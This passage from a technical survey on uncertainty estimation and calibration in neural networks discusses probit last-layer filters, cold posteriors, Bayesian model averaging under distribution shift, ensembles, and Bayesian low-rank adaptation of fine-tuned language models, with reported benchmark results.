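This results from treating each class as a separate yes-or-no event with probability Φ(a_k), then conditioning on exactly one "yes". To fit the weights, Marković and colleagues leave out the conditioning and treat the K events as independent. This simplified model never assigns the training labels a higher probability than the full model does, so its variational lower bound also holds for the full model. Under the simplified model, every update also keeps the weights Gaussian, with one covariance Σ for all classes.

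For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. Add a small variance q, the process noise, to every weight. The covariance becomes Σ + qI and the means stay the same.
2. Add the information from the batch. If the rows of X are the batch's features, the new precision is (Σ + qI)⁻¹ + XᵀX.
3. For each example and class, imagine a noisy score equal to a_k plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where the label reveals only the sign. Compute the expected noisy score given that sign.
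4. Fit the mean weights to these expected scores by regularised least squares, and repeat steps 3 and 4.

For example, when the current score is 0, the expected noisy score is 0.80 for a positive label and −0.80 for a negative one. When the current score is 2 and the label is positive, the expected noisy score is 2.06, so that data point hardly changes the weights. Marković and colleagues repeat these two steps between 32 and 256 times per batch and rescale the scores each time to speed up convergence.

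Step 2 does not use the labels or the predicted probabilities, so the filter counts every example in full, and its covariance would shrink quickly without the process noise. In a Laplace approximation, by contrast, an example that the network fits with near-certainty adds almost no curvature.

### How the process noise sets the uncertainty

Suppose each batch adds a precision of 1 in some direction and the variance starts at 1. Without process noise, the variance after 30,000 batches is 1/30,001, or about 0.00003, and the correction has practically disappeared. In general, if each batch adds precision λ, process noise makes the variance settle near

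√(q/λ)

as long as λq is small. With λ = 1 and q = 0.0001 it settles near 0.01, about 300 times higher. The filter then behaves as if it remembered only about the last 100 batches.

This forgetting makes sense when the earlier layers are also training, because the features change and old evidence becomes out of date. Fixed features don't drift, and Marković and colleagues justify the process noise by its effect on calibration. They also train on the same images many times. The median number of passes at the best evaluation ranges from 13 to 686, depending on the dataset. A filter without forgetting would count each image again on every pass.

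The covariance is therefore partly tuned. The researchers choose q by validation NLL, much as one would choose a temperature. The best value also depends on the length of training. In their measurements, it fell from about 10⁻⁴ at 781 steps to 10⁻⁶ at 5,004 steps, in line with their rule that q should be inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps. An uncertainty that came only from the limits of the training data would not depend on a setting like q.

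To make a prediction, the method divides every class score by

s(x) = √(1 + q‖x‖² + xᵀΣx)

where x includes a constant 1 for the bias. This has the same form as the probit correction, without the factor π/8 because the model uses Φ from the start. The average of each Φ(a_k) is exact. The final class probabilities are not an exact average of p_k, because the method corrects the scores first and conditions on a single class afterwards. Marković and colleagues call s(x) an input-dependent temperature.

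### Results on fixed features

The main baseline was an ordinary linear layer with a temperature fitted on held-out labels. All methods used the same stored features and the same budget of 30,000 steps, and each result is an average over about ten runs. With the largest DINOv3 network, the probit layer had the best accuracy and NLL on all five classification tasks. The table gives some of the NLL results.

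| Dataset | DINOv3 size | Probit filter | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | Largest | 0.257 | 0.372 |
| Oxford Pets | Largest | 0.171 | 0.214 |
| CIFAR-100 | Largest | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Oxford Pets | Smallest | 0.464 | 0.437 |
| Food-101 | Smallest | 0.408 | 0.387 |
| DTD (textures) | Smallest | 0.622 | 0.595 |

With the smallest network, the probit layer calibrated worse than the fitted temperature on three of the five tasks. Marković and colleagues tuned every method only on the largest network and reused those settings on the others, so any of the methods may perform better on small networks than these results show.

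The gain on Stanford Cars is weaker evidence for a varying temperature than it looks, because the probit layer also classified more images correctly, 92.9% against 88.4%. As Marković and colleagues note, s(x) doesn't change the predicted class, so the differences in accuracy must come from the mean weights. More correct answers lower NLL even if calibration stays the same.

The published settings for Stanford Cars, q = 0.000026 and a batch size of 256, also imply that s(x) hardly varied. With these settings, in the filter's steady state, xᵀΣx averages at most about 0.10 over the training images, and q‖x‖² at most 0.002. The average s(x) is therefore at most about 1.05, which would lower a score of 3 to 2.86. A correction this small is unlikely to explain the drop in NLL from 0.372 to 0.257. Most of the gain probably comes from the mean weights and the different output function.

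The other Bayesian baseline was the variational last layer (VBLL), here with a separate learned variance for each weight. With the largest network, its accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the ordinary layer's on all five tasks, so differences in accuracy distort this comparison much less. On familiar data, VBLL did not achieve a lower NLL than the fitted temperature, a single constant, on any of these tasks. On Stanford Cars, its NLL was 0.388, compared with 0.372 for the fitted temperature.

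To isolate the effect of s(x), one would keep the probit layer's mean weights and replace s(x) with a single fitted constant. Marković and colleagues do not report that comparison. They rely on NLL and the Brier score, and omit ECE because it depends on the choice of bins.

### Results after training the whole network

Marković and colleagues also trained the largest network end to end on ImageNet for two epochs. They tested it on held-out ImageNet photographs and on four shifted datasets with the same classes. The shifted datasets include sketches, artistic renditions and photographs chosen to be difficult, and the figures for shifted data are averages over all four.

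| | Fitted temperature | VBLL | Probit filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ImageNet | 88.8% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| NLL, ImageNet | 0.389 | 0.403 | 0.374 |
| Accuracy, shifted | 83.2% | 83.7% | 84.0% |
| NLL, shifted | 0.719 | 0.704 | 0.696 |

The accuracies are much closer here than on Stanford Cars, and a further comparison suggests that the probit layer's confidences themselves were better. After one epoch, the probit layer had an NLL of 0.376. Every run with the ordinary layer at some point exceeded the probit layer's accuracy at that stage, but none got its NLL below 0.387. The probit layer also matched the ordinary layer's final accuracy, NLL and Brier score in half the time.

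But the researchers trained the whole network separately for each method, using that method's own loss function, so the features differ as well as the last layer. The result supports the complete training method but doesn't show how much the varying temperature contributes. The result also depends on tuning q properly. In one run, the researchers kept the q chosen for much shorter training, and the final NLL was 0.405, worse than the fitted temperature's.

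VBLL did worse than the fitted temperature on ImageNet itself but better on the shifted data. This fits the pattern in the older experiments, where uncertain weights helped more under shift. The temperature was fitted on familiar photographs and stays fixed when the inputs change. But on sketches, the probit layer had the worst NLL, at 1.33, compared with 1.29 for the fitted temperature and 1.25 for VBLL.

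### Why better detection is not better calibration

The probit layer's clearest advantage was in detecting unfamiliar images. Marković and colleagues set each method's confidence threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images and measured how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Fitted temperature | VBLL | Probit filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
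| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 and house numbers | 27.6% | 25.6% | 17.9% |

The covariance probably accounts for part of this. When a different version of the hyperparameter search gave q = 10⁻⁶ for CIFAR-10 instead of 0.006, the share of house numbers that went undetected tripled, which removed most of the advantage over VBLL. This is the closest thing to a test without the varying temperature, but changing q also changes the mean weights, because q determines how long each batch influences the filter.

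On CIFAR-100, the same probit layer had the best detection and the worst NLL of the three methods. This is possible because detection depends only on the order of the confidences. For example, suppose a classifier gives every familiar image a confidence of 0.6 and every unfamiliar image 0.5. It separates the two groups perfectly, but if it is right on 95% of the familiar images, it is badly underconfident.

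Detection benchmarks also cannot penalise low confidence on unfamiliar images, because every answer on those images is wrong. Excessive variance makes confidence too low on familiar images, where most answers are right, but this affects detection scores only if it changes how images rank by confidence. In David's rerun on CIFAR-100, the correction raised AUROC from 80.3% to 87.4% while nearly quadrupling ECE.

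Marković and colleagues also tracked how well their networks detected artistic renditions of ImageNet classes during training. Detection peaked partway through and then got worse for all three methods, even though accuracy and NLL were stable or still improving. AUROC fell from its peak by 5.9 percentage points for the ordinary layer and 7.3 for the probit layer. As the networks became more confident on ordinary photographs, they also became more confident on the renditions.

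Better calibration doesn't necessarily improve decisions that depend on ranking inputs by uncertainty. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) applies fitted temperatures of 1.19 and 1.35 to models that label each pixel of an image as one of two classes. The temperatures don't change which pixels are the most uncertain, so a rule that sends the most uncertain ones to a human picks the same pixels. With more than two classes, a temperature can reorder inputs somewhat, because confidence also depends on how many other classes are plausible.

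Even two tasks that both depend on ranking can favour different methods. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet with a 50-layer ResNet. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at choosing which familiar photographs to decline to classify, but ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting images from very different datasets. A system that must both give good probabilities and flag unfamiliar inputs could use a fitted temperature for the probabilities and the logit variance only for flagging, where the variance's scale doesn't matter.

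## Why averaging over weights can still leave confidence miscalibrated

Averaging over uncertain weights is guaranteed to give calibrated confidence only if the average is exact and the prior and the likelihood (the probability that each weight setting gives to the training labels) correctly describe how the data arose. Neither condition holds for a typical image classifier, which helps explain why a single fitted temperature often does as well as averaging.

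### What exact averaging guarantees

Suppose the true weights are a random draw from the prior, and the labels follow the probabilities that those weights give. The posterior average p(y | x, data) is then the actual probability of label y, given the input and the training data. A classifier that answers with the most probable class, with confidence C, is therefore right with probability C:

P(right | x, data) = C

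Averaging over all the cases in which the confidence equals some value c gives

P(right | C = c) = E[P(right | x, data) | C = c] = c

which is the definition of perfect calibration. The first equation holds for each input separately, so the guarantee covers unfamiliar inputs too, as long as the choice of input reveals nothing more about the true weights.

Averaging over weights means averaging over many possible problems, each with its own true weights. Suppose the logit at some unfamiliar input is 2 in half of these problems and −2 in the other half, and the training data can't distinguish them. The posterior average probability of the positive class is then 0.5, which is correct on average across the problems, but in any one problem the true probability is either 0.88 or 0.12.

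Expected negative log-likelihood (NLL) is lowest at the true probabilities, so if the prior and likelihood are correct, no other prediction from the same data can have a lower NLL on average than the exact posterior's prediction. If changing the posterior consistently improves predictions, then the prior or the likelihood must be wrong, or the computation inaccurate.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, checked this on small networks with one to three layers of ten hidden units. They generated the data from the same prior and likelihood they used for inference. As the theory predicts, the unmodified posterior gave the best predictions.

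### When a sharper posterior predicts better

On real data, Wenzel and colleagues got a different result. They raised the posterior to the power 1/T:

p_T(w | data) ∝ (p(data | w) p(w))^(1/T)

Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, while a T below 1 gives a more concentrated "cold" posterior, as if each training example had occurred 1/T times. This temperature acts on the distribution over weights, whereas temperature scaling acts on the logits. In a Laplace approximation, cooling doesn't change the trained weights but multiplies Σ by T, which weakens the probit correction. For a mean logit of 4 and a logit variance of 10, T = 0.1 reduces the variance to 1 and raises the corrected confidence from 0.858 to 0.967.

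Wenzel and colleagues sampled the weights of a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and of a text network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. At T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the usual way. Cooling the ResNet's posterior below T = 0.1 clearly improved accuracy and NLL, and even T = 0.0001 beat both T = 1 and the single network. ECE improved as well. For the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

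They called this the cold posterior effect and found traces of it in earlier papers, many of which had used temperatures below 1. In one case, the low temperature came from a programming mistake.

Inaccurate sampling does not seem to explain the effect. On small synthetic problems, the sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate method available, and on CIFAR-10 the effect persisted across batch sizes from 32 to 256. The prior over weights was a poor description of CIFAR-10, because networks with weights drawn from it tended to assign nearly all images to the same few classes. However, changing the prior variance did not remove the effect.

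### Curated labels, augmented images and label noise

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, argues that the likelihood is mostly to blame, because benchmark images are not a random sample. The people who assembled CIFAR-10 and ImageNet left out ambiguous pictures. In Aitchison's simplified model, S people label each image independently, and it enters the dataset only if they all agree. The probability of a unanimous label y is then

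p(y | x, w)^S

so the usual likelihood, which counts one label, understates the evidence. Suppose one weight setting gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. A single "cat" label favours the first setting by a factor of 1.5, but ten unanimous labels favour it by a factor of 58. Cooling the posterior has roughly the same effect as counting the missing labels.

Aitchison tested this with a version of the CIFAR-10 test set in which about 50 people had labelled each image. Cooling helped a lot when he trained on one label per image, but hardly at all when he used all of them. He acknowledges that the extra labels strengthen the likelihood much as cooling does, so this result alone doesn't show that curation caused the original effect.

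In a more direct test, he trained one network on images of randomly chosen galaxies and another on images of galaxies whose volunteer labels agreed most. As the temperature fell, NLL and the error rate changed by a factor of about three on the curated images but by about 20% on the random ones. In a third test, adding random errors to CIFAR-10 labels removed the benefit of lowering the temperature and eventually reversed it.

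Some benefit remained on the uncurated galaxies, and Aitchison expects there to be other causes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) also describes curation as only a partial explanation.

Data augmentation is another cause. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) reran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 with and without the random flips and crops that researchers usually apply to training images. They also tried both batch normalisation, which makes the network's output for one training image depend on the others in its batch, and filter response normalisation, which treats each image separately.

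| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling the posterior helped when the training data were augmented and hurt when they were not, whichever normalisation the network used. The film-review experiment had no augmentation, so its result needs another explanation. When Izmailov and colleagues sampled that network's weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, accuracy and NLL were best at T = 1, although slightly colder posteriors had a lower ECE.

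Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, work out why augmentation matters. At each step, the sampler sees one randomly altered version of an image. If there are K possible versions, the sampler ends up drawing from a posterior with the likelihood

Π_j p(y | version j, w)^(1/K)

All K versions together therefore count as one example. This is correct if the versions are so similar that the extra ones add no information. If they differ so much that each is as informative as a separate example, the posterior uses only 1/K of the evidence, and a temperature of 1/K would restore it. Real augmentations fall in between, so the theory doesn't provide a single correct temperature.

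Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the softmax likelihood overstates label noise. They consider a prior under which every combination of class probabilities is equally plausible for a training image. After one label, the average probability of the labelled class among C classes is

2 / (C + 1)

For 100 classes this is 2%, which is far too low if nearly all the labels are right. Setting T = 0.01 counts the label 100 times, which raises the probability to 50.5%. These figures leave out what the network learns from other images, and they assume all class probabilities are equally plausible, which isn't true of the actual prior over weights. They therefore illustrate the problem but don't measure its size.

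Their remedy adds a prior that favours near-certain predictions on the training images, whatever the class. In practice, they fit the logits to target values. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, this model reached nearly its best accuracy at T = 1, while the standard softmax model needed T = 0.001. This supports their explanation, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the confidences were calibrated.

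No single cause seems to account for every case. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that any one of the three can produce the cold posterior effect alone. A chapter by Yijie Zhang and colleagues in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves more generally that a wrong prior or likelihood leads to the effect only if the posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data less closely than it should. A cold posterior can therefore correct excessive uncertainty, but how much cooling to apply depends on the data and the training method. Choosing T by held-out NLL tunes the size of the correction to labelled data, much as temperature scaling does.

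### Exact averaging on corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues also used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to test how well a nearly exact average performs on CIFAR-10. The method treats the weights as the position of a particle moving over the posterior landscape. It gives the particle a random push at the start of each trajectory, then accepts or rejects the point where it ends up. Every step requires a pass through all the training images. They used a 20-layer ResNet, 40,960 training images without augmentation, and 512 specialised processors. They collected 720 weight settings from three independent runs, which took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

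The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images and corrupted versions of them. Langevin sampling takes less computation: it uses small batches of data and omits the accept-or-reject step.

| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational network | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% |
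| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |

The most accurate approximation to the posterior, which was nearly exact, performed best on ordinary images and worst on corrupted ones. Even on ordinary images, its confidence tended to be lower than its accuracy, while the single network was very overconfident. The ensemble and the variational network average over weights more crudely, but they were the best calibrated on this task.

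In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) trace the failure on corrupted images to weights that the training data never constrain. The corner pixels of MNIST digits, for example, are always black, with a value of zero. Any weight that multiplies such a pixel has no effect on the training predictions, so its posterior is the same as its prior. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the weight to zero, but each posterior sample gives it a random value. If noise makes the corner pixels of a test image nonzero, it has no effect on the trained network, while the sampled networks multiply it by random weights and pass the result to the next layer.

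The posterior also equals the prior in a direction of the first layer's weights whenever the corresponding weighted sum of the input features is constant across the training set. In convolutional networks, the argument applies to the small image patches that each filter covers. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed the prediction on MNIST by adding noise in the directions along which the training images varied least. This noise damaged the averaged predictions but hardly affected the trained network's.

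The loss of accuracy can be large. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a 20-layer ResNet sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for a single trained network. On foggy or brightened MNIST digits, one version of the sampled network did no better than chance, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. Cold posteriors helped with some kinds of noise but made little difference on average.

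This result doesn't contradict the calibration guarantee, which covers unfamiliar inputs only if the prior is right. An independent Gaussian prior on every weight treats a corner pixel as just as likely to matter as one in the middle of the digit. Izmailov and colleagues therefore propose a prior for the first layer with covariance

αC + εI

where C is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. Weights then have little variance in directions along which the inputs never vary. This made the sampled networks competitive with ensembles under many shifts, though on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast they still did worse than a single trained network.

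The two-class probit correction avoids the loss of accuracy because it keeps the trained network's predicted classes. Izmailov and colleagues similarly note that in models that are linear in their weights, averaging usually gives the same prediction as the trained weights. But the same unconstrained directions can still distort confidence. Suppose a linear classifier has 100 pixels that were black throughout training, and a corruption raises each of them to 0.3. With a prior variance of 1, this adds 100 × 0.3² = 9 to the logit variance. For a prediction with a mean logit of 4 and almost no variance before the corruption, confidence would fall from 98% to 87%. Accuracy stays the same because the trained weights for those pixels are zero, so a classifier that was calibrated before the corruption becomes underconfident.

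### When unfamiliar inputs have familiar features

A last-layer method can't distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar one with the same features, so it gives both the same confidence. Researchers call this feature collapse.

More training examples of the familiar kind don't help, because in the earlier example with a common and a rare feature, they would shrink the variance for every input that the network maps to the common feature alone, even inputs of a completely different kind.

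Collapse is a natural result of training, which rewards features that separate the known classes but does not reward keeping other information. For example, a network could learn to tell cats from dogs mainly by ear shape, and then give a fox nearly the same features as a cat. Collapse may also explain why Kristiadi and colleagues' last-layer correction left a CIFAR-10 network 99.7% confident on noise images found by a deliberate search, although they did not test this explanation.

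Treating all the weights as uncertain can help, because the gradient of the logit with respect to the earlier weights may differ even when the last-layer features are the same. Another approach is to train the network so that different inputs keep different features. Jeremiah Liu and colleagues proposed such a method in 2020, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It applies to residual networks, in which each block adds a correction g(h) to its input h. SNGP limits the size of the weight matrices so that g changes by at most c times as much as its input, with c below 1. For two inputs h and h′, the distance between the block's outputs is then

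at least (1 − c)‖h − h′‖ and at most (1 + c)‖h − h′‖

The lower limit prevents the block from mapping different inputs to the same output. The variance of SNGP's Gaussian-process last layer is small near the training features and rises to the prior variance far from them.

The lower limit weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, ten blocks could still shrink a distance by a factor of about 1,000. The limit also doesn't cover layers that reduce the number of features, since these must discard some differences. Distance between pixel values is also a poor measure of difference in meaning. Moving a cat a few pixels to the left can change the pixel values more than replacing its face with a fox's.

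In Mucsányi and colleagues' softmax experiments, SNGP had a worse NLL than a Laplace approximation on familiar images, so preserving distances doesn't by itself give better probabilities there. The comparison doesn't measure how well SNGP handles unfamiliar images, which is its main purpose.

### Several solutions instead of one

Even with informative features, a Gaussian around one set of trained weights leaves out other solutions that fit the training data. In their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study, Izmailov and colleagues plotted the posterior on a plane through three weight settings from the same run. The three settings appeared to lie on separate peaks, so the researchers expect Laplace and variational approximations to miss many good solutions.

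These solutions can disagree strongly. On some test images, some sampled networks gave the true class a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0. Most of the uncertainty in the average then comes from disagreement between confident networks, and a narrow Gaussian around one network's weights can't reproduce that disagreement.

A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their predictions. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, an ensemble of 50 networks chose the same class as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 91.5% of test images, compared with 88.8% for the variational network and 85.5% for a single network. Ensembles therefore approximate the Bayesian average better than expected for a method often considered non-Bayesian. They also avoid the problem with corner pixels, because weight decay pushes the weights that the training data don't constrain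 close to zero in every network.

A mixture of Laplace approximations, which Runa Eschenhagen and colleagues proposed in 2021, combines both ideas. It fits a Gaussian around each member of an ensemble and averages the resulting predictions. For M equally weighted members with mean logits m_i and variances v_i, the two-class version is

p ≈ (1/M) Σ_i σ(m_i / √(1 + πv_i/8))

The next table applies this to three networks in two situations. In the first, the networks predict different classes, and in the second, they predict the same class but their weights are less certain.

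| Logits | Variance of each | First network, corrected | Ensemble | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, −3 | 2 | 0.977 | 0.674 | 0.675 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 10 | 0.905 | 0.976 | 0.853 |

When the networks in the ensemble disagree, averaging their predictions accounts for almost all of the reduction in confidence, and a correction around the first network alone misses most of it. If the networks agree, the average stays confident, and only the Gaussians around their weights reflect the remaining uncertainty. This matters far from the training data, where every member of a ReLU ensemble can assign the same class a probability close to 1. Training the mixture of these Gaussians takes as much compute as training the ensemble, and unlike a single two-class correction, the mixture can change the predicted class.

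Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, study multiple solutions in a case where they can compute the posterior prediction exactly. Their networks predict a number instead of a class. The last layer's weights have a Gaussian prior, but the earlier weights can take only a finite number of settings, 200,000 in their first experiments. Each setting gives a Gaussian prediction, and the full prediction is a weighted mixture of these.

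With ten input features, up to 98% of the settings received a non-negligible weight for some network and training-set sizes. With more features, a single setting often dominated when the number of training examples was close to the number of last-layer weights. But a random sample can easily miss good settings, so Fisher and Marzouk also constructed 1,000 settings that explain the training data equally well. Many of these gave different predictions for a new input. They conclude that an approximation around one solution is overconfident compared with the full posterior.

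Fisher and Marzouk also increased the number of training examples, input features and hidden units in fixed proportions. The spread of the predictions did not shrink, and in the cases they summarise it grew, because the larger network had more ways to fit the data and the choice among them still depended on the prior. They demonstrate this for two-layer networks with specially constructed weight settings, so it may not hold for large classifiers with ordinary priors.

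If it does hold, a more faithful approximation could make confidence less well calibrated. A Gaussian around one solution is narrower than the full posterior, but the full posterior may be too wide, as the underconfident Hamiltonian Monte Carlo predictions on CIFAR-10 suggest. The two errors can then partly cancel and leave the Gaussian better calibrated, but checking whether they do requires labelled test data.

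## Weight uncertainty in fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning a large language model on a few hundred or a few thousand examples leaves the adjusted weights poorly determined, so accounting for their uncertainty should help. Doing so greatly reduces overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, but a fitted temperature often works nearly as well. The main methods average over the weights by sampling instead of using the probit formula.

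### Answer letters as classes

A language model assigns a logit to every possible next token. To use it as a classifier, researchers put a question and its lettered options in the prompt and apply the softmax to only the logits for the answer letters. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct letter.

In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with seven billion weights, on six sets of questions. The smallest set, Winogrande-small, has 640 training questions, each asking which of two options fills a gap in a sentence. After 5,000 steps of four questions each, the model had been trained on each question about 31 times. It answered 67.4% of the test questions correctly with an ECE of 31.2%, which implies a mean confidence of almost 99% if it was overconfident throughout. Its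 NLL was 3.15, compared with 0.69 for assigning each option a probability of 50%.

This happens because further training on examples the model already gets right keeps raising its confidence, as Guo and colleagues described for image classifiers. On BoolQ, which has about 9,400 training questions, the same 5,000 steps covered the data only twice, and the ECE was 4.0%.

Fine-tuning can make a model more accurate while making its probabilities worse. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the eight-billion-weight version of Qwen3, an open model, on Winogrande-small. Accuracy rose from 51% to 76%, but negative log-likelihood (NLL) worsened from 1.66 to 2.61.

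### Laplace-LoRA step by step

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each pretrained weight matrix fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank-8 correction, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

Yang and colleagues treat only these adapter weights as uncertain, about six million in Llama 2. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, has five steps:

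1. Fine-tune the adapters in the usual way.
2. Treat each A and each B as a separate layer and compute its KFAC curvature.
3. Choose the prior variance, by marginal likelihood or by NLL on held-out questions.
4. For a new question, compute the answer logits f and their gradients J with respect to the adapter weights. Linearising the model gives the logits a Gaussian distribution with mean f and covariance Λ = JᵀΣJ.
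5. Draw sets of logits from this Gaussian, apply the softmax to each set and average the results. The alternative is a closed formula such as the probit approximation.

In step 2, one of the two Kronecker factors for each adapter matrix is as large as the original weight matrix, so Yang and colleagues store only its largest components. Discarding the rest removes curvature, which can only increase the estimated logit variance.

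Fitting the posterior added 1–5% to the memory needed for fine-tuning and little to the time. Prediction takes more computing resources because step 4 needs gradients. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as an obstacle where those resources are limited. Samplawski and colleagues found that Laplace-LoRA's memory use at prediction grew much faster with model size than that of any other method they tested.

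### Results on Llama 2

The first table gives results for two of the six tasks, with the prior variance chosen by marginal likelihood. OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions with four options. Dropout averages ten runs, and the ensemble averages three separately fine-tuned models. Accuracy and ECE are in per cent.

| Method | Winogrande-small: accuracy / ECE / NLL | OpenBookQA: accuracy / ECE / NLL |
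|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 67.4 / 31.2 / 3.15 | 78.7 / 16.1 / 0.99 |
| Dropout | 67.8 / 29.4 / 2.81 | 79.5 / 15.0 / 0.95 |
| Ensemble | 68.0 / 24.7 / 2.46 | 79.3 / 13.3 / 0.87 |
| Laplace, last layer | 67.4 / 22.8 / 0.98 | 78.7 / 15.8 / 0.97 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 67.3 / 2.1 / 0.60 | 78.9 / 6.4 / 0.65 |

Laplace-LoRA removed most of the overconfidence and left accuracy almost unchanged. Dropout and the ensemble helped much less. But this ranking depends on the model. On RoBERTa-base, a smaller and older language model, dropout had a lower ECE than Laplace-LoRA on three of six text-classification tasks.

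To compare their method with temperature scaling, Yang and colleagues fitted both the temperature and the prior variance on a held-out 20% of the training questions. They also took the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested it on six shifted sets, two of school science questions and four of exam questions in computer science, engineering, law and health. The next table shows averages over the six familiar sets and over the six shifted sets. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between methods.

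| Method | ECE, familiar | NLL, familiar | ECE, shifted | NLL, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 18.0 | 1.42 | 19.2 | 1.29 |
| Dropout | 17.3 | 1.31 | 19.0 | 1.28 |
| Fitted temperature | 6.4 | 0.60 | 14.7 | 1.20 |
| Laplace, last layer | 5.4 | 0.61 | 11.3 | 1.15 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 4.8 | 0.57 | 12.9 | 1.17 |

Scaling by a single temperature gave most of the improvement on familiar questions. Laplace-LoRA's NLL was 0.01 to 0.05 lower on all six sets. On the shifted sets, its advantage was similar in size but less consistent, and the model stayed overconfident with every method. On the law questions, the best NLL was 1.49, worse than the 1.39 from assigning each of the four options a probability of 25%.

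The last-layer method did far better here than in the first table. On Winogrande-medium, its ECE fell from 22.6% to 3.8% when the prior variance came from held-out questions instead of the marginal likelihood. Its earlier weakness was therefore largely due to the choice of prior variance rather than to ignoring the other layers.

Laplace-LoRA is most useful when labels are too scarce to hold any out. When tuned using the marginal likelihood instead of held-out questions, it had an average NLL of 0.60 on the familiar sets, the same as the fitted temperature.

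### How the probit formula fared

Yang and colleagues compared sampling logits from their full covariance with three approximations: sampling each logit independently, the Laplace bridge, and the probit formula, which divides each logit by its own factor. Full sampling consistently had the highest accuracy and one of the best negative log-likelihoods. The Laplace bridge was often the worst, and the probit formula and independent sampling were sometimes worse than full sampling. The researchers suspect the approximations do worse because all three ignore the covariance between logits.

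The covariance between answer logits can be large, since changing an adapter weight in an early layer may raise or lower them all together. Suppose two answers have mean logits of 15 and 13, variances of 12 and 8, and a covariance of 8. The difference between the logits then has a mean of 2 and a variance of 12 + 8 − 2 × 8 = 4.

| Method | Probability of the first answer |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.88 |
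| Probit correction of the difference, v = 4 | 0.78 |
| The same, ignoring the covariance, v = 20 | 0.66 |
| Each logit divided by its own factor | 0.47 |

The last formula reverses the answer. It has two errors: it omits the covariance, and it depends on the common level of the logits.

With only two options, as in Winogrande, one can apply the ordinary probit correction to the difference between the two logits and include their covariance. Yang and colleagues do not report that version, so their result is evidence against only the per-class formula. A formula would save little time anyway, because drawing a handful of logits thousands of times takes almost no time compared with running the language model and computing its gradients.

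### Later methods

*BLoB* (2024) replaced the Laplace approximation with a variational one. During fine-tuning, it learns a mean and a variance for every entry of the adapter matrix A. To predict, it draws ten sets of weights, runs the whole model with each and averages the probabilities.

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents TFB, a method that adds random noise to the weights of an already trained adapter. TFB searches for the largest amount of noise that changes the training NLL by no more than 0.3%. It needs no gradients or held-out labels, and it averages over ten sampled sets of weights.

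Shi and colleagues compared these methods on Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. The table shows average NLL over six familiar and four shifted question sets. "BLoB, mean weights" uses the mean weights BLoB learned, without sampling.

| Method | NLL, familiar | NLL, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Ensemble | 0.56 | 1.02 |
| TFB | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| BLoB, mean weights | 0.49 | 1.03 |
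| BLoB | 0.39 | 0.90 |

About 70% of BLoB's improvement in NLL on familiar questions remained without averaging over sampled weights, so it came from training with noise. Sampling mattered more for ECE than for NLL. On OpenBookQA, ECE was 9.8% for the point estimate, 6.4% for BLoB's mean weights, 2.9% for BLoB with sampling, and 7.2% for TFB.

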